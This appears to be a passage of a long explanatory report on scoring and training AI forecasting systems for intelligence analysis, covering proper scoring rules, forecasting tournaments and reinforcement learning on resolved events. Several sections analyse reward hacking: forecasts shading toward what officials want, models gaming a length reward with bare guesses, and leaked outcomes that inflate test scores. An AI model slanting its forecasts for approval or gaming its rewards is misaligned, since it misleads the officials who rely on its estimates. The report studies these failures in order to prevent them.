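A simpler rule might score only whether the outcome the system called more likely happened. Forecasts of 30% and 1% would then always earn the same score. Gneiting and Raftery classify this rule as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest forecast earns the best expected score, but so does an exaggerated one on the same side of 50%. Even a slight preference among readers for firm statements could therefore push the forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

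Grading by the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, is worse. When the evidence supports 30%, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, whereas a report of 0% has an expected loss of 0.30. Unless the evidence is exactly balanced, the best report under this rule is either 0% or 100%.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on questions with some of the relevant paragraphs missing, and rewarded it only for correct answers. It got 63.0% of test questions right. When the researchers asked for its confidence, the calibration error (here, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. Subtracting a Brier score for the stated confidence from the reward cut the error to 0.03, and accuracy barely changed, at 62.1%.

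Damani and colleagues also proved that this two-part reward gives a model no incentive to give answers it knows are wrong. If an answer has a probability r of being right and the model states r as its confidence, the expected reward is r − r(1 − r) = r², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination. With the logarithmic score instead, a model could earn more by knowingly giving a wrong answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. A strictly proper rule can therefore stop working as intended once a developer adds another reward, even one for being correct.

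### Adding a little approval

Now suppose the other reward is for pleasing the official. Let a be the probability that the official would like to hear, and let the system minimize

(p − x)² + λ(p − a)²,

where λ is the weight on approval. The expected value is q(1 − q) + (p − q)² + λ(p − a)². Setting its slope to zero gives 2(p − q) + 2λ(p − a) = 0, so the best report is

p = (q + λa)/(1 + λ).

This is a weighted average of the probability the evidence supports (q) and the probability the policymaker wants (a). With q = 0.3, a = 0.8 and λ = 0.25, it is 0.5/1.25, or 40%.

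| Weight on approval (λ) | Best report | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.210 |
| 0.05 | 32% | 0.211 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0.220 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.273 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.370 |

Any positive weight λ on approval shifts the forecast unless the official already prefers the forecast the evidence supports. The expected Brier score is flat at its minimum, so a small step from the honest probability toward the official's preferred forecast raises approval while barely reducing accuracy. For small λ, the shift is roughly proportional to λ, but the loss of accuracy is roughly proportional to λ². An agency that lowers λ until it no longer sees any damage to its Brier score may therefore still have a slanted system.

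The official may know something, but that knowledge is evidence, like the rumor in the earlier example, and already belongs in q. The approval term moves the forecast further than the evidence justifies.

Policymakers' approval might depend more on the word attached to a forecast than on its number. On the US agencies' scale, "likely" begins at 55%, so a reward that includes approval might add a bonus of 0.01 for any forecast at or above that level. If the AI believes the probability is 30%, reporting 55% would lower its expected accuracy score by 0.0625, which is more than the bonus, so it still does best by reporting 30%. If it believes the probability is 46%, reporting 55% would lower the score by only 0.0081, so it would report 55%. A small bonus like this leaves most forecasts unchanged but distorts those just below the threshold, which may be the ones that change a decision.

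The closest formal treatment is Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), which covers an expert with a stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the weather forecaster gets a small kickback if the mayor picks the hall. Under an ordinary scoring rule, the forecaster will exaggerate the chance of rain when the true chance is just below the level at which the mayor would pick the hall. Boutilier proved that, to keep the forecast honest, the payment must combine a proper score with a deduction that cancels whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If the mayor knows that gain only approximately, Boutilier's limit on the misreport shrinks with the square root of the uncertainty, so cutting the uncertainty a hundredfold tightens the limit only tenfold.

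Developers of an AI system seem to have an easier job than the mayor when approval is a separate term in the system's reward, because they choose the reward and can delete that term. Removing approval is harder when it is hidden inside a rating of something else.

### Separate channels for prose and probability

An obvious remedy is to have readers rate only clarity and relevance, which they are good at judging, and to score the probabilities only against outcomes. In the simplest version, the system minimizes (p − x)² − μc, where c is the clarity rating and μ its weight. If c depends only on the prose, the best p is still q, so the system learns to write well and gains nothing by shading its forecasts.

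The remedy fails if readers find agreeable reports clearer. If a clarity rating drops by k(p − a)² as the forecast p moves away from the reader's hoped-for value a, the product μk has the same effect as λ. When μ and k are both 0.5, their product is equivalent to a λ of 0.25, and the forecast returns to 40% even though no reader has rated the conclusion.

The halo effect, in which an overall impression colors judgments of separate qualities, could produce this leak. Thorndike described it in 1920, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) compared online workers who rated several criteria together with workers who rated them individually. The joint ratings were closer together, probably because of the halo effect, according to the study. Asking about clarity and relevance separately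 might therefore help a little, but it wouldn't stop readers' views of the forecast from affecting both answers.

Replacing the readers with an AI judge of clarity may not solve the problem either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly scores for different traits of an essay correlated after controlling for the essay's overall quality. The average correlation for AI judges was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. For human raters, the correlation ranged from 0 to 0.59 depending on the statistical calibration, so it is hard to say which group is worse. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding an irrelevant celebrity endorsement to the prompt shifted language models' judgments of business models by 12 to 13 percentage points. An AI judge's clarity scores might be similarly skewed if its input reveals which outcome a minister has publicly promised.

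None of these experiments tested whether people find a report clearer because its forecast is welcome, so the size of k is a guess. An agency could estimate it in a training exercise by randomly assigning officials reports that are identical except for a forecast of 30% or 80%, then comparing the clarity ratings. Hiding the number from the raters would be easier, but the surrounding argument would usually reveal whether the forecast is high or low.

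Even perfectly clean ratings could affect the probabilities, because the same parameters produce both the prose and the probability. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that judge whether programs contain bugs. Raising the reward for honest verdicts on buggy programs could also make a model call correct programs buggy. Similarly, a system that learns from its readers to write in a reassuring tone might also give more reassuring probabilities. Grading forecasts against outcomes would counter this, but only weakly when the shift is small.

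### What happens when a model trains on several rewards

Training on mixed rewards can do much worse than the best compromise between them, which the formula assumes it finds. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The two goals are compatible, since short correct solutions exist. But when the researchers simply added the rewards, the models stopped working through the problems and submitted bare guesses of about nine tokens. The larger of their two main models solved 63% of the problems in at least one of four attempts after training on correctness alone, but only 22% after training on the sum.

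Reducing the weight on the side reward wasn't a reliable fix. Another test gave the side reward to any negative answer, although few correct answers were negative. A weight of 0.1 didn't harm the larger model, but the smaller one ended up answering almost every problem with a negative number at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5.

The training algorithm partly explains why. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, has the model write a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and four of them earn the side reward. Those four end up with +1 and the others with −1, whether the side reward is worth 1 or 0.1. Similarly, if eight drafts about the ceasefire all state 30%, their outcome grades are identical, so readers' ratings alone determine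 which drafts GRPO reinforces, however little weight the ratings carry. If readers prefer a hopeful tone, that small weight would not reduce the preference's effect on the prose.

Li and colleagues largely prevented the collapse by giving the side reward only when the answer was correct. The larger model then solved 58% of problems, with responses 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. This is the most direct evidence on multi-part rewards, although the side rewards were artificial and did not include human approval.

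The fix is hard to apply to forecasts, because a 30% forecast is neither correct nor incorrect. Suppose an agency gave the clarity bonus only when the Brier score was below 0.05. An honest 30% forecast could never qualify, since its best possible score is 0.09. Reporting 20% instead would qualify seven times in ten and worsen the expected score by only 0.01, so the rule would again push forecasts toward the extremes.

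A stricter separation uses two models. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training one model to be both correct and easy to check made it less accurate than training it for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a "solver" for correctness, froze it, and trained a second model to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model could check them. The reward penalized the second model for changing the answer. On school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained on both goals. This comparison may overstate the advantage of using two models, because the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee also did not have people rate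 the results for clarity.

For a state analytic system, the equivalent would be to train a forecasting model only on outcomes and a separate writing model on readers' ratings. The agency would fix the probability before the writing begins, and a simple program could reject any report that changed it. The ratings then couldn't affect the probability through shared parameters, even if readers rated reports as clearer when they liked the forecast. The writing model could still describe the same 30% as "a real chance of peace" or "a probable collapse", and it could bury an unwelcome forecast or omit it. To prevent omissions, the agency could choose the questions before the forecasting model runs and print every answer in a table that the writing model can't edit.

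## What did forecasting tournaments and scorekeeping in intelligence agencies show?

The largest body of evidence on judging geopolitical analysis by outcomes comes from human forecasters. IARPA ran a tournament for them from 2011 to 2015 under its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, IARPA was responding to a National Academy of Sciences report that stressed the need to track the accuracy of analysts' probability forecasts.

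### The ACE tournament

*The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, describes a forecasting tournament in which five research teams recruited volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year. Every day each team sent its combined forecasts to an independent evaluator, who scored them against what happened. IARPA wanted the teams to beat the unweighted average of a control group's forecasts by more than 50%.

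The intelligence community chose the questions, because teams that wrote their own could have picked easy ones. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that it set more than 200 in the first two years, on topics such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. The evaluator averaged each team's Brier score over time, so a team gained by being right early.

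The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. All had a bachelor's degree, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training. The project randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see what others believed, or to work in teams of about 15. It also trained some of them in probability, teaching them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for wishful thinking.

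Tetlock and colleagues credit the training with improving accuracy by about 10%, and collaboration in teams or prediction markets with about another 10%. The largest gain, 35% over a simple average, came from how the project combined forecasts. Its algorithm gave more weight to people with good track records and then pushed the result away from 50%. A common formula for that last step raises the odds to a power. With a power of 2.6, odds of 7 to 3 (a 70% forecast) become about 9 to 1 (90%).

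Moving the average forecast closer to 0% or 100% makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. If five people each arrive at 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence supports a forecast above 70%. The adjustment makes less sense for five drafts from a single language model, which all draw on the same training data and probably the same sources.

Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book, quoted by the blog Slate Star Codex (2016), reports that the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The government case study gives a margin of about 70% after two years. If these figures are reductions in the Brier score, a 60% margin would lower a control group's score from 0.20 to 0.08.

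These margins show what a team can achieve by using scores, because the project used them to decide whom to weight more heavily and to check whether its training worked. They don't show the effect of being scored, since the evaluator scored the control group by the same rule. Forecasters in the tournament also had no minister to please, and they could stay anonymous, which, according to the case study, made it easier for them to risk giving numbers. ACE is therefore good evidence that outcome scores can improve forecasts, but weak evidence on whether they would still do so if forecasters were also rewarded for approval.

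The project did show that its scores measure skill. Each year it moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters". Their scores did not slide back toward the average the next year, as they should have if luck explained their success. In the second year, the superforecasters' averaged forecasts beat the target that IARPA had set for the fourth. An agency choosing among analysts or AI models needs a score that persists in this way.

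### Where the 30% claim came from

The tournament is best known for the claim that its forecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. The claim appeared in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* on 1 November 2013. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts.

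The data people usually cite for the claim come from a later study. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where US analysts traded shares in events for points on a classified network. A share that yields 100 points if a ceasefire collapses, and trades at 30, implies a 30% chance of collapse.

Goldstein's team found that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market on 139 questions that ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. This account comes from Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column came out, and the two do not know what figures Ignatius had seen.

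The 34.7% figure compares two ways of combining forecasts, the market price and an algorithm called "all surveys logit", which weighted the forecasts of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters together and pushed the result toward 0% or 100%. The figure does not compare individuals, and the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. Some of the confusion came from people associated with the project. A 2017 paper by Mellers and colleagues described the result as superforecasters beating US analysts, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that Good Judgment's website had used imprecise language.

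*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, looked at the study's other comparisons. The volunteers' prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, while a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 34.7% therefore seems to come from the algorithm. Goldstein's team also chose that algorithm after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

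These results don't show that classified information is useless for forecasting. To test that, researchers would need to apply the same algorithm to forecasts from similar analysts with and without classified access. The market may also have measured expertise poorly. One commenter on the Arb review pointed out that an analyst of the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the ruble, for a break or out of curiosity.

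The scoring may also have favored the volunteers. Goldstein's team averaged each question's Brier score over the days it was open, and a question closes early if the event happens. Suppose a ceasefire has a 30% chance of collapsing on day 10 and otherwise lasts the full 100 days. A forecast made on day 1 counts for a tenth of the question's score if the ceasefire collapses, but only a hundredth if it holds. The forecast of collapse with the best expected score for that day is

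(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 81%,

although the true probability is 30%. The Brier score is strictly proper for a single forecast, but averaging it in this way is not. As technicalities and colleagues note, the rule gave the project's volunteers a reason to overstate such events, while the markets used a logarithmic rule that did not. An agency that trained an AI system on this average would be teaching it to raise false alarms. Dividing by the full 100 days in both cases, and counting the days after a collapse as zero, would remove the bias.

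### The classified market against written reports

The classified market looked better when researchers compared it with the agencies' own reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018) drew 99 forecasting questions from 41 reports that combined the views of leading analysts from several agencies. The reports gave their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each forecast implied. The same questions went onto the market. The researchers had written resolution rules in advance for all but 28 loosely worded questions, and the government organization that produced the reports had reviewed those rules.

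The market's forecasts had a mean absolute error of 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports. Absolute error rewards exaggeration if forecasters know in advance that it will be used to score them, but the Brier score gave the same result. The market could draw on later news because its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But when readers took current events into account, the reports' error fell only to 0.394.

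The reports and the market were both poorly calibrated, and tended to predict events that did not happen. Of the 24 events to which the reports seemed to give a chance of around 70%, eight happened. Of the 15 to which the market gave a similar chance, four did.

The readers often disagreed about what a report had forecast. On 22 of the 83 questions that had two or more readers, their estimates were at least 50 percentage points apart. If trained analysts can read the same report as forecasting 20% and 70%, a minister can easily read it as giving whichever forecast is more welcome, even if the writer slanted nothing.

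The psychologist David Mandel raised several objections in 2019. The readers had given their own forecast on each question just before estimating what the report implied, and Mandel doubted that they could keep the first from influencing the second. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.52. Across the five readers, the accuracy of their own forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they attributed to the reports, although this is based on only five data points. Mandel argued that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it.

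The forecasts those five made alone, before reading the reports, were about as accurate as the market's. Their accuracy fell when they had to guess what a report meant. This suggests that some of the 0.416 is noise from the guessing, which makes the reports look less accurate than what the analysts actually believed. Traders on the market could also choose their questions, decide when to trade and see how they had scored, whereas analysts who write reports mostly take the questions and deadlines they are given.

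Mandel's objections seem to me strong enough that the study can't settle which method forecasts better.

It does support the narrower point that forecasts in words are hard to grade fairly. Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, with forecasts stated in numbers or fixed probability terms from the start.

In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecasts away from the one implied by the report they had just read, and in 32 of those cases their forecasts became more accurate. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the reports' explanations had helped readers even where the forecasts had not.

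### Canada's running score

Traditional analysis did much better in Canada. Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves the Canadian cabinet's support office and other senior officials. The forecasts covered March 2005 to December 2011 and had an average Brier score of 0.074. Mandel recalls in the magazine Policy Options that Barnes was already tracking how the unit's forecasts turned out when Mandel offered to do the statistics.

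The analysts gave each forecast a number from 0/10 to 10/10 in internal versions of their reports. Officials never saw these numbers. Two experts from outside the division later recorded the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of a sample of 50 forecasts that both coded.

The forecasts were on the right side of even odds 94% of the time. Their main fault was underconfidence. The analysts gave less extreme probabilities than their record justified, so events they called 75% likely happened more than 75% of the time. Mandel and Barnes found that treating each 75% as 90%, and adjusting the other steps on the scale similarly, cut the typical gap between the forecast probability and the actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. An agency can make this correction only if it has tracked how its forecasts turned out. It also has to tell its readers about the correction, because they may already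 be adjusting for the analysts' caution.

Analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious when they must defend their work to several skeptical audiences. Fear of blame pulls a forecast toward 50%, whereas politicization pulls it toward the answer policymakers want. Even so, the analysts seldom gave probabilities between 40% and 60%.

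The study can't show whether the forecasts leaned toward what ministers wanted, because the researchers coded each forecast for difficulty, importance, time frame and the analyst's experience, but not for which outcome the government preferred. The earlier arithmetic showed that a modest slant reduces accuracy only slightly, so one could be present even in a record this good.

Also, only part of the unit's work could be scored against outcomes. Of 3,881 judgments in the reports, 25% were explanations and another 15% were conditional forecasts, such as what would follow if a government fell. Some of the remaining forecasts had no number because they used words like "could" or "might". Among those with a number, about 20% had an ambiguous outcome, usually because the forecast was too vague. That left 1,514 forecasts to score, or 39% of all the judgments. Leaving out the unnumbered and ambiguous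 forecasts made the score look only slightly better. It worsened from 0.074 to 0.090 when ambiguous outcomes received partial credit, and to 0.097 in a separate check that treated the forecasts without numbers as 50%.

In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the Canadian researchers Mandel and Barnes (2017) then tested whether easy questions explained the result. They examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used probability words clear enough to convert into numbers. Accuracy was again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. The reports' key judgments were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts made with near certainty should have been the easy ones, but they distinguished what happened from what didn't less well than more cautious forecasts did. This is evidence against the idea that the analysts had mostly been forecasting the obvious, although it can't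 rule it out.

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of this work and found that accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own interpretations of terms like "likely". The forecast a policymaker takes away can therefore be much less accurate than the one the analyst made. Mandel and Irwin recommend printing numerical probabilities, which would be easy for an AI system to do.

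### Why the scores can't be ranked

Canada's Brier score of 0.074 is much better than the average of about 0.25 for the forecasts that readers inferred from the US reports, but the gap may reflect differences in the questions rather than in the forecasters' skill. If a system gives a 5% chance of a coup to each of 100 stable countries, and two of them have one, its average score is about 0.02. An excellent forecaster of very close elections might struggle to get below 0.20.

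Adjusting for the score's difficulty term doesn't solve the problem, because that term depends only on the share of events that happened, and rewording a question can change that share. "The president will lose power this year" and "the president will stay in power this year" are equally easy to forecast. If a set asked the first about half of the stable countries and the second about the other half, its difficulty would be about 0.25, the maximum, even though hardly any of its questions were hard. The Canadian set mixed both kinds of wording, so its difficulty of 0.240 doesn't prove that its questions were hard.

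The methods also differed. Canada's analysts chose what to forecast as they wrote their reports, whereas ACE's forecasters answered questions set by others. Canada scored each forecast once, but ACE scored forecasts daily until a question closed, by which time the answer was often fairly clear. To be ranked fairly, forecasters must answer the same questions at the same time, with the same deadline. An agency comparing AI systems needs the same conditions, because each vendor may quote a score from a different set of questions.

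### When IARPA scored machines

IARPA also ran programs that scored forecasts made by software. In one, Open Source Indicators, research teams built systems that issued warnings from public data. One of these systems, EMBERS, began forecasting civil unrest in ten Latin American countries in November 2012, using tweets, news, blogs and economic data. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe it in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014). Each warning gave a date, a place, a type of protest and the group likely to take part, and an independent team checked it against a record of protests reported in newspapers. EMBERS forecast the rise and fall in the number of protests in Brazil in June 2013.

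Grading warnings is harder than grading answers to fixed questions, because the grader must also count the events that the system missed. A system that warned of a protest in São Paulo every day would miss very few protests but raise many false alarms. EMBERS included a component that held back some warnings, so its developers could trade missed events against false alarms. Comparing warnings with outcomes can show how many errors of each kind a system makes, but someone still has to decide which kind is worse. Policymakers can legitimately take part in that decision, and can do so before they know what the system will forecast.

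IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested people and machines together. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a system called SAGE, in which 1,085 people worked on 398 forecasting problems over eight months. The combined system was more accurate than a baseline of people who had no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters also did better when they saw machine forecasts than when they saw only historical data. The machine forecasts came from statistical models, not the language models that researchers now test against superforecasters.

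### Why routine scoring did not take hold

US intelligence agencies had a working prediction market and a winning forecasting algorithm, but did not use either routinely. By 2020 the market had collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one interviewee's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. None of the paper's interviewees knew of any attempt to include ACE-style polls in finished reports. The National Intelligence Council temporarily took over the market, then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a mature system was not a research agency's job. Funding ended in 2020.

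Some analysts had opposed scoring on principle. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that works for the US government, collected their objections in 2010. One was that when a forecast event doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong. That is true of a single forecast but not of a hundred. Others said that analysts must warn policymakers before they are confident, and that the real value of analysis is understanding rather than prediction. Analysts can warn early by giving a probability, such as a 15% chance of war, which can still be scored. The objection about understanding is stronger, as the experience of the readers who learned from reports with poor forecasts suggests, but it is a reason to grade explanations as well as forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, also judge that the arguments against scoring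 are generally unfounded.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the obstacles between June 2021 and May 2022. They sorted the answers into five possible barriers, and an interviewee could name several.

| Barrier | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Little interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Little knowledge of the tools' accuracy | 48% |
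| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Several of the problems came from bureaucratic politics. No office was responsible for bringing new analytic tools into all the agencies, and analysts gained nothing professionally by using them. The market also gave senior and junior analysts an equal voice, which threatened the existing hierarchy. One interviewee thought middle managers would fear a permanent record of where they had been wrong.

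Lack of interest came mainly from policymakers. One interviewee argued that most high-stakes decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought the tools had made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Many interviewees believed that analysts' incentives would have changed if a single senior official had asked to see the crowd's forecast. If so, whether agencies keep scoring forecasts against outcomes depends partly on policymakers' approval, because agencies tend to fund what their most important readers ask for.

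Sixty percent of interviewees favored requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. One said this would make it harder for others to politicize or cherry-pick the analysis on its way up the chain of command. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality.

These are the opinions of a small group. The researchers found most of them through earlier forecasting projects, so they probably think better of forecasting than most of their colleagues do. The main question was also about how to make new forecasting programs permanent, rather than why this one had failed. But the interviewees had seen the program from the inside, and their account fits what happened to it.

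An AI system would remove some of these barriers. It can attach a number to every forecast with almost no staff time, and it has no career to protect. But a bad score could still damage the careers of the managers who bought it, so they may be just as reluctant to keep a record of its mistakes.

A recent proposal from the research organization RAND, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), is meant to reduce the resistance. It presents forecasting as a supplement to methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which analysts argue from an adversary's point of view. Analysts might accept this more readily than a market that competes with their reports. But some office would still have to record the forecasts and look up the outcomes, and no agency would take on that job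 when the market needed a permanent host.

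## How are language models trained on resolved events, and how accurate are they?

Developers can train a language model to forecast using events that have already happened, provided they happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. For example, the training text wouldn't include a ceasefire signed six months after the cutoff, even if the developer already knows about it. Developers can therefore collect thousands of such events, ask the model to forecast each one, and score the forecasts immediately.

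### The training loop

In an example from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), the model had to predict, as of 3 December 2025, whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire agreement before 1 March 2026. It received summaries of ten news articles published before 3 December and the resolution criteria, which ruled out informal understandings and one-sided pauses.

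A separate model, the resolver, works out what happened. *Future-as-Label* (2026), also by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the resolver, which could read later news but never saw the forecasts. The researchers discarded any event it couldn't resolve with high confidence.

The model in training then writes several forecasts for the same question, each with its own reasoning. Suppose it writes four, which put the chance of a ceasefire at 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and there is no ceasefire. The Brier scores are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.125. Subtracting each score from the average gives +0.115, +0.085, +0.035 and −0.235. The algorithm makes the words of the first three forecasts, including their reasoning, slightly more probable, and the words of the fourth less probable.

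If the evidence really supported 30%, this step trained the model in the wrong direction, just as a single roll of Levy's die can mislead. Training favors 30% only on average, over many questions.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on each question only once, in chronological order. When the model trained on the same questions repeatedly, it memorized the outcomes and stopped learning to forecast. Other systems, such as *FutureWorld* (2026), train every day on questions that are still open.

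### Questions written from the news

Prediction markets supply too few questions for much training, so developers have language models write more. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) started with 248,321 news articles. One model wrote up to three questions about each, with resolution criteria and a short answer, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. Another model rejected questions that the article didn't clearly answer and kept the best one per article. Of about 745,000 questions, 52,183 passed all the filters. *AlphaBet* (2026) repeated the process with newer articles.

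Chandak and colleagues preferred open-ended questions because a model can get a yes-or-no question right by luck about half the time, and training then reinforces any bad reasoning behind the guess. A model is much less likely to guess the answer to an open-ended question, such as the name of a prime minister. However, training on open-ended questions alone did not improve yes-or-no forecasts, so the final training set also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

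### How the future leaks in

More than 40% of the generated questions that passed selection contained the answer word for word. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training improved forecasting once they removed the leaked answers. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

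If information about the outcome leaks into a test, the model looks better than it is. Search engines are a common cause. A publisher may update an article after the event but leave the original date on it, and a search engine's ranking can reflect what later turned out to matter. Chandak and colleagues used an archive of monthly news snapshots instead of live search. They also used only articles published at least a month before each question's resolution date, in case a newspaper had reported the event late.

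The choice of questions can also leak information. A developer in 2026 might collect questions of the form "Will the ceasefire collapse before 2028?" and keep only those with a known answer. Every answer would be yes, because nobody can know yet that a ceasefire lasted until 2028. A model could learn to predict collapse whenever the deadline is far off, and it would score well on a test built the same way. To avoid this, Turtel and colleagues (2025) tested only on questions whose original closing date was before they assembled the data.

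It is harder to check whether the model's original training data included the outcomes. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen3 models, has not published their knowledge cutoff, and the models' own answers about it are inconsistent. To be safe, Chandak and colleagues tested only on events after the models' release in April 2025. The test questions in *Future-as-Label* start in February 2025, so Qwen3's original training data might have included some of the outcomes. Qwen3 would have had the same advantage before the forecasting training, so this probably does not explain most of the improvement.

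Leaks of the outcome are hardest to prevent when the model runs its own searches. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) passed every search result through three filters. The first blocked prediction-market sites, the second dropped pages dated after the forecast, and the third used a language model to look for indirect hints of the outcome. An intelligence service training on its own archive would need similar checks, because an analyst may have corrected an old report after the event.

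### What the experiments found

In the 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and 100,000 generated questions. On 1,265 new questions, the median of seven forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, better than the 0.202 for o1, which was then one of OpenAI's leading models and probably ten to a hundred times larger. Polymarket's own prices did much better, at 0.151. But in a simulation that placed a one-share bet on every question, the model made a profit of $52 and o1 made $39. The model's profit suggests that its forecasts contained some information that the prices lacked.

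*Future-as-Label* reports that training Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions improved its Brier score by 27% on 293 human-written Metaculus questions and by about 19% on 500 generated questions. The trained model beat Qwen3-235B, which is seven times larger, on both sets. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model barely helped, so the gain did not come from averaging out noise. But the untrained model scored 0.247 on the Metaculus questions, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Much of the 27% improvement may therefore come from the model learning to give sensible probabilities at all.

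The forecasting startup Mantic trained a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" Mantic describes the work in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Mantic's software researched each question first. The model then described several scenarios, giving each a weight and a probable timing, and a tool turned these into a probability. Training raised the model's score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models of the time. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

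| Experiment | Model | Training questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 110,000 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| *Future-as-Label*, Metaculus questions | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Brier reward | gpt-oss-120b | 7,076 | 0.186 | 0.165 |
| Thinking Machines and Mantic | gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000 | 38.6 points | 45.8 points |

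The first three rows give Brier scores, where lower is better. They can't be ranked because each experiment used different test questions. Lightning Rod Labs, which ran all three experiments, has question-writing software to promote, and Mantic sells forecasts. Chandak and colleagues, who are academics, found similar gains. Their OpenForecaster-8B, with only 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than the untrained gpt-oss-120b on 302 open-ended questions. It also became better calibrated on science and general knowledge tests unrelated to forecasting.

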